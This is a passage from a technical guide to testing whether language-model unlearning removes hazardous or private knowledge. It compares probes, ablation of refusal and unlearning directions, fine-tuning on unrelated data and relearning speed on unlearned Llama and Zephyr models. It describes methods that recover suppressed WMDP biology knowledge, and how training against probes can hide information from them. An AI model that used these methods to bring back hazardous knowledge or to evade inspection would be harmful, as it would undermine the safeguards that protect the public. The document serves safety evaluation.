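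The corrected figure may overstate what is left, though, because leaving out one text at a time can itself produce wrong answers. Suppose there are three texts, and the differences between each text and its paraphrase along some direction are 2, −1 and −1. These average zero, so the two classes have the same mean. With the first text left out, the other two average −1, and the probe learns that memorised texts lie lower than their paraphrases, which is wrong for the first text. With the second or third left out, the remaining two average +0.5, and the probe learns the opposite rule, which is wrong for the text left out.

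The probe is always wrong here, even though no direction separates memorised texts in general from their paraphrases. Reversing its predictions would work on these three texts but not on a new one. If PGA mainly equalises the averages of the two classes, that could partly explain why the probe is always wrong. Running the probe on memorised texts that PGA never used would settle whether it does.

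Correcting the sign also raises the average score of a useless probe. With seven texts, random guesses average 50% accuracy before the correction and 65.6% after it. Choosing the best layer raises the average further. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the corrected accuracy at the best layer was 92.9% or higher in about 5% of shuffles.

This weakens their claim that other unlearning methods leave the trace intact. In their comparison, the corrected accuracy at the last layer was 0.929 for the original Pythia-70M and for the versions unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO and IDK training, and 0.857 for the version unlearned by RMU. The 0.929 threshold applies to the best of several layers, so the threshold for a single layer should be lower, but judging these accuracies requires a null distribution for exactly the same measurement. The evidence from 30 texts is stronger, but it covers only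 the original model.

Another of their experiments provides no evidence about erasure. Five published unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 1.000 on a small transformer that had memorised one secret. The memorised class contains only one text, so none can be held out for testing and the probe can always fit it. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that such a probe reaches 1.000 by construction.

### Why a probe loses value after a model trains against it

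PARS and PGA both use probes in training. A low score on those probes shows that the training worked as intended, but not whether the information is gone. Training may have moved the information to where those probes can't read it.

Suppose a hidden state represents Canberra as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and Sydney as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two cities, so a linear probe fails. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney, so a probe with a hidden layer can distinguish them perfectly. Training a model against linear probes penalises representations that those probes can detect, so it doesn't penalise this one.

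This concern arises in practice with PGA, which trains against a probe that reads only the last token. When Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead, a new linear probe reached a corrected accuracy of 0.914 to 0.955 at layers 3 to 5, and the best of eight kinds of classifier reached 0.979.

They then extended the training to these averages, but each round of training lowered accuracy for little more than the probe it targeted. At layer 3, the new linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.548, while the best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.789. Accuracy at the last layer was back at 0.929.

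The same caution applies to the party example in the PARS paper. The decoder at layer 28 produced nonsense for the PARS model, but PARS had trained against that layer and three others. A better test would use other layers, another kind of probe, or an intervention such as ablation. The relearning results are therefore more informative about PARS, although relearning supplies some of the forgotten text.

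### How to run a fitted probe

A fitted probe is most useful when a tester can compare models that differ only in whether they ever learned the facts. The following procedure makes that comparison and keeps most answers leaked by the probe's training out of the result.

1. **Split by fact or person.** Keep all questions about the same author, article or fact on the same side. With 20 forgotten TOFU authors, train the probe on 16 and test it on the other four, then rotate until every author has been in a test group. Splitting by person doesn't remove patterns that hold across people, so the later steps are still necessary.

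2. **Fix the probe in advance.** Decide on its size, its layer, the length of its training and which output counts as a yes before looking at any test results. Reducing the hidden states to 50 numbers, by a method that doesn't use the labels, cuts a four-option probe on Zephyr from 16,384 weights to 200. If the choice of layer is uncertain, make it using only the training authors. Avoid any kind of probe that the unlearning method trained against.

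3. **Run the same probe on a never-exposed model.** Train a fresh copy of the probe on that model's hidden states, with the same questions, split and settings. Do the same for the original model, to check that the probe can find the answers when they are there. For WMDP, which lacks such a model, a tester can instead train a classifier on the wording of the questions and options alone. This catches clues in the text but not everything that a model could infer from general biology, so a success remains weaker evidence.

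4. **Report the difference.** Suppose the probe scores 70% on the original model, 62% on the unlearned model and 41% on the never-exposed model, with four options per question. The unlearned model is 37 points above guessing, but 16 of those points need no exposure to the facts. The evidence of retention is the remaining 21 points, out of the 29 that separate the original from the never-exposed model. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole people or facts, because 20 questions about one author are not 20 independent observations.

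## Judging recovery, with six models tested three ways

An independent researcher ran three tests on the same six unlearned models, so their results can be compared directly. All six are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that scores 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Unlearning lowered their scores to between 26% and 35%. The replication mentioned earlier, which ablated random directions in an RMU model, was part of this work.

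The developers of the six models had used RMU, NPO, gradient difference (GradDiff), IDK-AP (a form of "I don't know" training), and two variants, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, designed to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The researcher first ablated the refusal direction, then ablated the direction that unlearning had added, and finally fine-tuned each model on school mathematics.

For each direction, the researcher also ablated several random directions and a matched control direction built by the same procedure. The matched control is the stricter comparison because ablating a direction computed from real hidden states can remove much more than ablating a random one.

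### One valid refusal test out of six

The refusal directions came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Before looking at any biology scores, the researcher checked on held-out requests whether ablating the direction stopped each model from refusing.

Only ILU-RMU passed this check cleanly. Ablation cut its refusals from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not rise, and neither control direction changed it. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, less than 4% of the accuracy this model had lost. So refusal is not what keeps ILU-RMU from answering, which is unsurprising because RMU doesn't teach a model to refuse.

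The other five models have no valid result. Ablation only partly reduced refusals in the RMU model. The NPO and NPO-ILU models produced text too incoherent to count refusals in, and GradDiff's text was too degraded to interpret. This test should suit IDK-AP best, but that model no longer refused any AdvBench requests, so there was no refusal to remove. A direction computed from questions the model declines for lack of knowledge would have been a better choice.

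### Ablating what unlearning added

The second test uses the method from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (July 2024), which ablated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered | Biology accuracy, before ablation and at best afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6%, 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3%, 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0%, 53.9% |
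| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9%, 42.1% |

For RMU, the calculation is

gap recovered = (53.9 − 28.0) / (73.2 − 28.0) = 25.9 / 45.2 = 57%

The matched and random controls produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed about the same. The researcher confirmed no recovery for GradDiff or NPO-ILU.

### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

The third test was to fine-tune each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. This changes the weights, but the problems contain almost no information about virology.

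| Method | Biology, before and after | Gap recovered | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, 69.5% | 92% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0%, 57.8% | 61% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8%, 49.3% | 48% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2%, 40.4% | 14% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4%, 54.1% | 59% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2%, 44.3% | 37% | 54.7%, 57.1% |

The gap is again to the original model's 73.2%. The original model's score after the same fine-tuning would be a fairer ceiling, because fine-tuning on mathematics lowered MMLU in four of the six models and might also lower the original's biology score.

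RMU recovered far more this way than through ablation, so its 57% in the previous test underestimated what the weights still held. The result agrees with earlier experiments on Zephyr in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning on GSM8K or news articles undid both RMU and NPO, and it undid RMU faster.

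Wang and colleagues designed ILU to prevent this. Their training adds a penalty to the unlearning objective:

λ × (gradient of the loss on another dataset, with respect to a scale factor on the model's output)²

Keeping this gradient near zero is meant to limit what later fine-tuning changes. In the six-model comparison, the rise after fine-tuning was 41.4 points for RMU and 23.8 for ILU-RMU. But ILU did not protect against ablation, which recovered slightly more of the gap for ILU-RMU than for RMU. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore does not prove removal. Wang and colleagues give GSM8K as an example of a dataset for the penalty. If the developers used it for these models, the ILU models had been trained to resist the third test, and fine-tuning on other data might recover more.

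GradDiff's MMLU score was at the level of guessing before fine-tuning and more than doubled afterwards, so the researcher attributes the rise in its biology score to a general recovery of ability. The model was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which can't have taught it history or law, so fine-tuning must have restored access to abilities that were still in the weights. But this doesn't establish that hazardous knowledge was among them, because general biology knowledge and skill at multiple-choice exams can also raise a WMDP score.

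### Reading what the model writes

A model can choose the right letter without being able to explain the answer. The researcher therefore had the ablated RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their reasoning, and compared answers that ablation had made correct with answers that were correct both before and after ablation.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Reasoning contradicts it or is incoherent |
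|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the newly correct answers had supporting reasoning, so the multiple-choice score overstated how much usable knowledge had returned. But many of the answers that had been correct all along were also contradictory, compared with about 7% in the original model. Much of the bad reasoning is therefore a lasting effect of unlearning, so contradictory answers aren't necessarily lucky guesses.

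The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each group contained only 30 answers. With 12 supported answers out of 30, the 95% interval for the 40% figure runs from 25% to 58%. Even the difference between 40% and 63% could be due to chance. The researcher also graded answers after the mathematics fine-tuning and saw a similar pattern, but that sample was smaller and the grading wasn't blind.

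The mismatch is largest for NPO, which had the highest gap recovered after ablation but produced incoherent text whatever the prompt. The researcher also dismisses NPO-ILU's rise after fine-tuning as a shift in which letter scores highest. That explanation is incomplete, because a shift unrelated to the answers would leave accuracy near 25%, and NPO-ILU's 44.3% is about 16 standard errors above that. Something in the model must track the right option, even if the model can't produce the answer in its generated text.

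Feng and colleagues found that conclusions can change with the format of the test. The optimised prefix that gave 53.9% when the model chose a letter gave only 26.3% when it had to write its answer. They also fine-tuned unlearned models, which then recovered the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when scored by letter, but not when scored by the average log-probability of each option's text. The shortfall was clearest for NPO. Part of any such drop comes from the harder format, so recovery has to be judged against the original model's score in the same format.

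Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats side by side. Łucki and colleagues noticed the same problem with their prefixes, which could make the RMU model hold a conversation again, though many of its answers were wrong and overconfident.

Automatic scores for free text can err in the other direction, by missing information that a model still reveals. In TOFU experiments, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that some models scored close to zero on probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio but still gave the sensitive information in other words. It recommends having a language model grade replies by their meaning rather than their wording.

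The grader, whether a person or a model, should see answers from the original, unlearned and recovered models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample should include answers that stayed wrong, so that the tester can see how often a model writes fluently about biology but chooses the wrong answer. About 200 answers per group would narrow the interval around a rate of 40% to seven points either way.

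### The floor is above 25%

A model that never learned the hazardous material can still score well above chance on WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, once with all the data and several times after filtering out text on the hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178. The filtered models are the closest thing to models that have never seen the material WMDP tests.

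| Model | All questions | Questions with shortcuts | Questions without those shortcuts | Option text scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The shortcuts are clues in the options. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three large models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The "shortcuts" column covers these 405, and the next column covers the other 868.

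In the six-model results, NPO-ILU scored 44.3% and IDK-AP 40.4% after fine-tuning. Both are below the 46% that a rule based on length would get, so neither score is good evidence that hazardous knowledge came back.

No one has trained a never-exposed version of Llama-3-8B, so its score can only be estimated roughly. Strong filtering lowered the score of O'Brien and colleagues' model by 12.9 points, or 46% of its score above chance. Llama scored 73.2%, so the same drop in points would leave it at 60%, and the same proportional drop would leave it at 51%. The ablated RMU, ILU-RMU and NPO models all scored between these two values. Ablation clearly restored something that unlearning had suppressed, but that might be mostly general biology and shortcuts. RMU's score of 69.5% after fine-tuning is well above this range, which makes it much stronger evidence of recovery.

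The same estimate for Zephyr gives a floor of 46% to 52%. Łucki and colleagues report accuracies after ablation of 64.7% for RMU, which is far above that floor, and 45.1% for NPO, which is just below it.

The test format in the last column of the table avoids this problem. The tester measures the probability of each option's text separately, adjusted for length, so the model never sees the options together. The test leaves out 197 questions that don't work in this format. The filtered models then fall to about chance, so any clear rise above 25% is more likely to reflect knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the six-model study, scores 46.3% in this format, so a recovery could show as a rise of up to about 21 points.

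### Choosing the best of many settings

The researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for each of NPO, NPO-ILU, GradDiff and IDK-AP, and reported the best. Choosing the best of 16 inflates scores even when no setting works.

Suppose that all 16 settings leave a model guessing. Each then scores 25% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

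Even if all 16 settings are useless, the best should score about 2.1 points above chance, because the highest of 16 independent normal values lies on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean. About one such search in twenty will produce a setting more than 3.3 points above chance.

This matters little for the six models, whose gaps are around 40 points. IDK-AP's rise of 7.2 points is about three times what selection alone would produce. The effect is much more important when the gap is small. NPO had lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only 9.9 points, so the best of 16 useless settings could appear to recover nearly 20% of the gap.

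Real settings overlap and often give the same answers, so the true inflation is usually smaller than this calculation implies. A tester can avoid the inflation by choosing the setting on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half. The tester can also run the same search on the control directions and compare the best result with the best control result.

### After a null result

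Before interpreting an unchanged score, the tester should check that the model still works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, count forgetting as irreversible only if brief relearning fails to restore the forgotten material and the model's other abilities stay near their original level. They made Yi-6B, an open model, unlearn text by gradient ascent in 100 successive requests. At a high learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0% and reached only 2.1% after relearning. Accuracy on the retain set also fell to 0% and reached only 1.8% after relearning, so the unlearning had ruined the model rather than successfully removed the text. At one-sixth of that learning rate, relearning brought both scores back to about their original levels.

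If the model works, the tester should next try other directions, including a direction for missing knowledge, a separate direction at each layer, and steering vectors from the unlearning of other facts. More directions don't always help. When Łucki and colleagues ablated the first principal component of the hidden states in their NPO and DPO models, the biology scores didn't significantly improve and MMLU fell by about ten points. They had more success deleting weights that mattered for the forget set but not for MMLU. Removing 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights raised the biology score by at least ten points for every method.

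**Fine-tuning on unrelated data.** This can undo suppression that no single direction captures. Łucki and colleagues used just ten examples from the retain set, with three passes over them:

| Data for fine-tuning | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Five forget-set examples (best result) | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

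For RMU, the ten examples were extracts of at most 1,024 tokens each from general biology papers. They can't have contained the roughly 400 additional answers the model got right. For NPO and DPO, the examples were multiple-choice questions, so they also gave the model practice with the format.

Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to five retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues obtained it with five examples from the forget set, whose text may contain some of the answers. The figure to cite for unrelated data is 61.6%.

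O'Brien and colleagues provide a control for this test. They fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, and the biology scores didn't change. Models protected by circuit breaking, a later technique built on RMU, quickly lost their protection under the same fine-tuning. In another experiment, training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the score on the 868 questions by only two points, in the filtered and unfiltered models alike. Those models could already handle the format, so an unlearned model that handles it badly could gain more.

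The data used to retrain the model should be unrelated to the forgotten subject. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores often rose, even though the documents were meant to contain no correct answers. They suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning*, Hu, Fu and colleagues got an unlearned model to output harmful knowledge about bioweapons by training it on public medical articles. The articles may have supplied some of that knowledge, so this recovery is weaker evidence of retention than one after training on mathematics problems.

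Data can also be too different from the forget set to restore any unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended mostly on how closely the new data matched the sentence structure of the unlearned text, and less on its similarity to the test questions. Feng and colleagues found that models recovered from fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. If mathematics problems have no effect, the tester should therefore try text that has the same form as the forget set but covers another subject.

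A more demanding test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that accuracy on the held-out facts should stay low if unlearning has removed the information and the facts are independent. The facts in TOFU are not fully independent, so this test needs the same controls as a fitted probe.

**Comparing relearning speeds.** The last step trains the unlearned model on the material it was meant to forget and measures how quickly it learns. Because this training supplies the answers, a high score alone is not evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning. The score must rise faster than it does in a model that never saw the material.

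Without that comparison, fast relearning can be mistaken for the recovery of earlier knowledge. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with almost no code in the Rust programming language wrote code that compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on all the data. After both trained on another 500 million tokens of ordinary data, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%. The first model nearly caught up even though it had hardly any earlier knowledge of Rust to recover.

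O'Brien and colleagues saw much slower learning. Their filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the forbidden biology. No general figure can therefore separate relearning from learning for the first time. The unlearned model has to be compared with one that never learned the material, and the two have to match in size and general ability and train on the same text.

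*Lost but not erased* (2026) demonstrates the comparison with speech models. A model first learned German, then lost it while training on another language. It relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training on German (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%). This advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on German, which indicates that the trace of German was mainly in those layers. An effect this small would be easy to miss with one training run per model.

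For WMDP, the practical course is to apply the unlearning method to O'Brien and colleagues' public unfiltered model and use one of their filtered models as the control. The filtered models can't serve as controls for Zephyr or Llama, which have different architectures and training data. The filtering was also imperfect. The keyword list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test, so a little relevant material probably got through, and the filter removed much harmless biology.

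Unlearning may itself slow later training, which could hide a surviving trace, so the tester should also apply the same unlearning method to the filtered model and compare how quickly the two unlearned models learn. O'Brien and colleagues have already released both versions for circuit breaking.

### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the tester chose the settings on separate questions and that the inputs contained almost no answers.

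| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score rises well above that of a never-exposed model after the same test, the written answers make sense and general ability is steady | The knowledge was still in the weights, and unlearning had suppressed it |
| The score rises, but no higher than a never-exposed model's | Something returned, but it may be general knowledge or skill at the exam |
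| The letter score rises, but the model can't write the answers, although the original model could | The model has information that helps it choose an option, but usable knowledge has not returned |
| The forget-set score and general ability both rise from the level of guessing | Unlearning had damaged the whole model, and only a never-exposed model of similar ability can show whether the forgotten knowledge survived |
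| Ablation switches refusal off on held-out prompts, but the forget-set score doesn't change | Refusal of that kind isn't what blocks the answers, and the knowledge may still be there |
| The direction fails its check, or the model writes nonsense on every subject | The test wasn't valid, so there is no conclusion |
| Ablation restores nothing, but unrelated fine-tuning raises the score above a never-exposed model's after the same fine-tuning | The knowledge was still in the weights, and its suppression doesn't depend on the directions tested |
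| Ablation and unrelated fine-tuning restore nothing, but the model relearns faster than a matched never-exposed model | A trace survives, though it may not amount to the facts themselves |
| Ablation and unrelated fine-tuning restore nothing, relearning is no faster than in a matched never-exposed model and other abilities are intact | Removal is the best explanation, as far as these tests could have detected a remainder |
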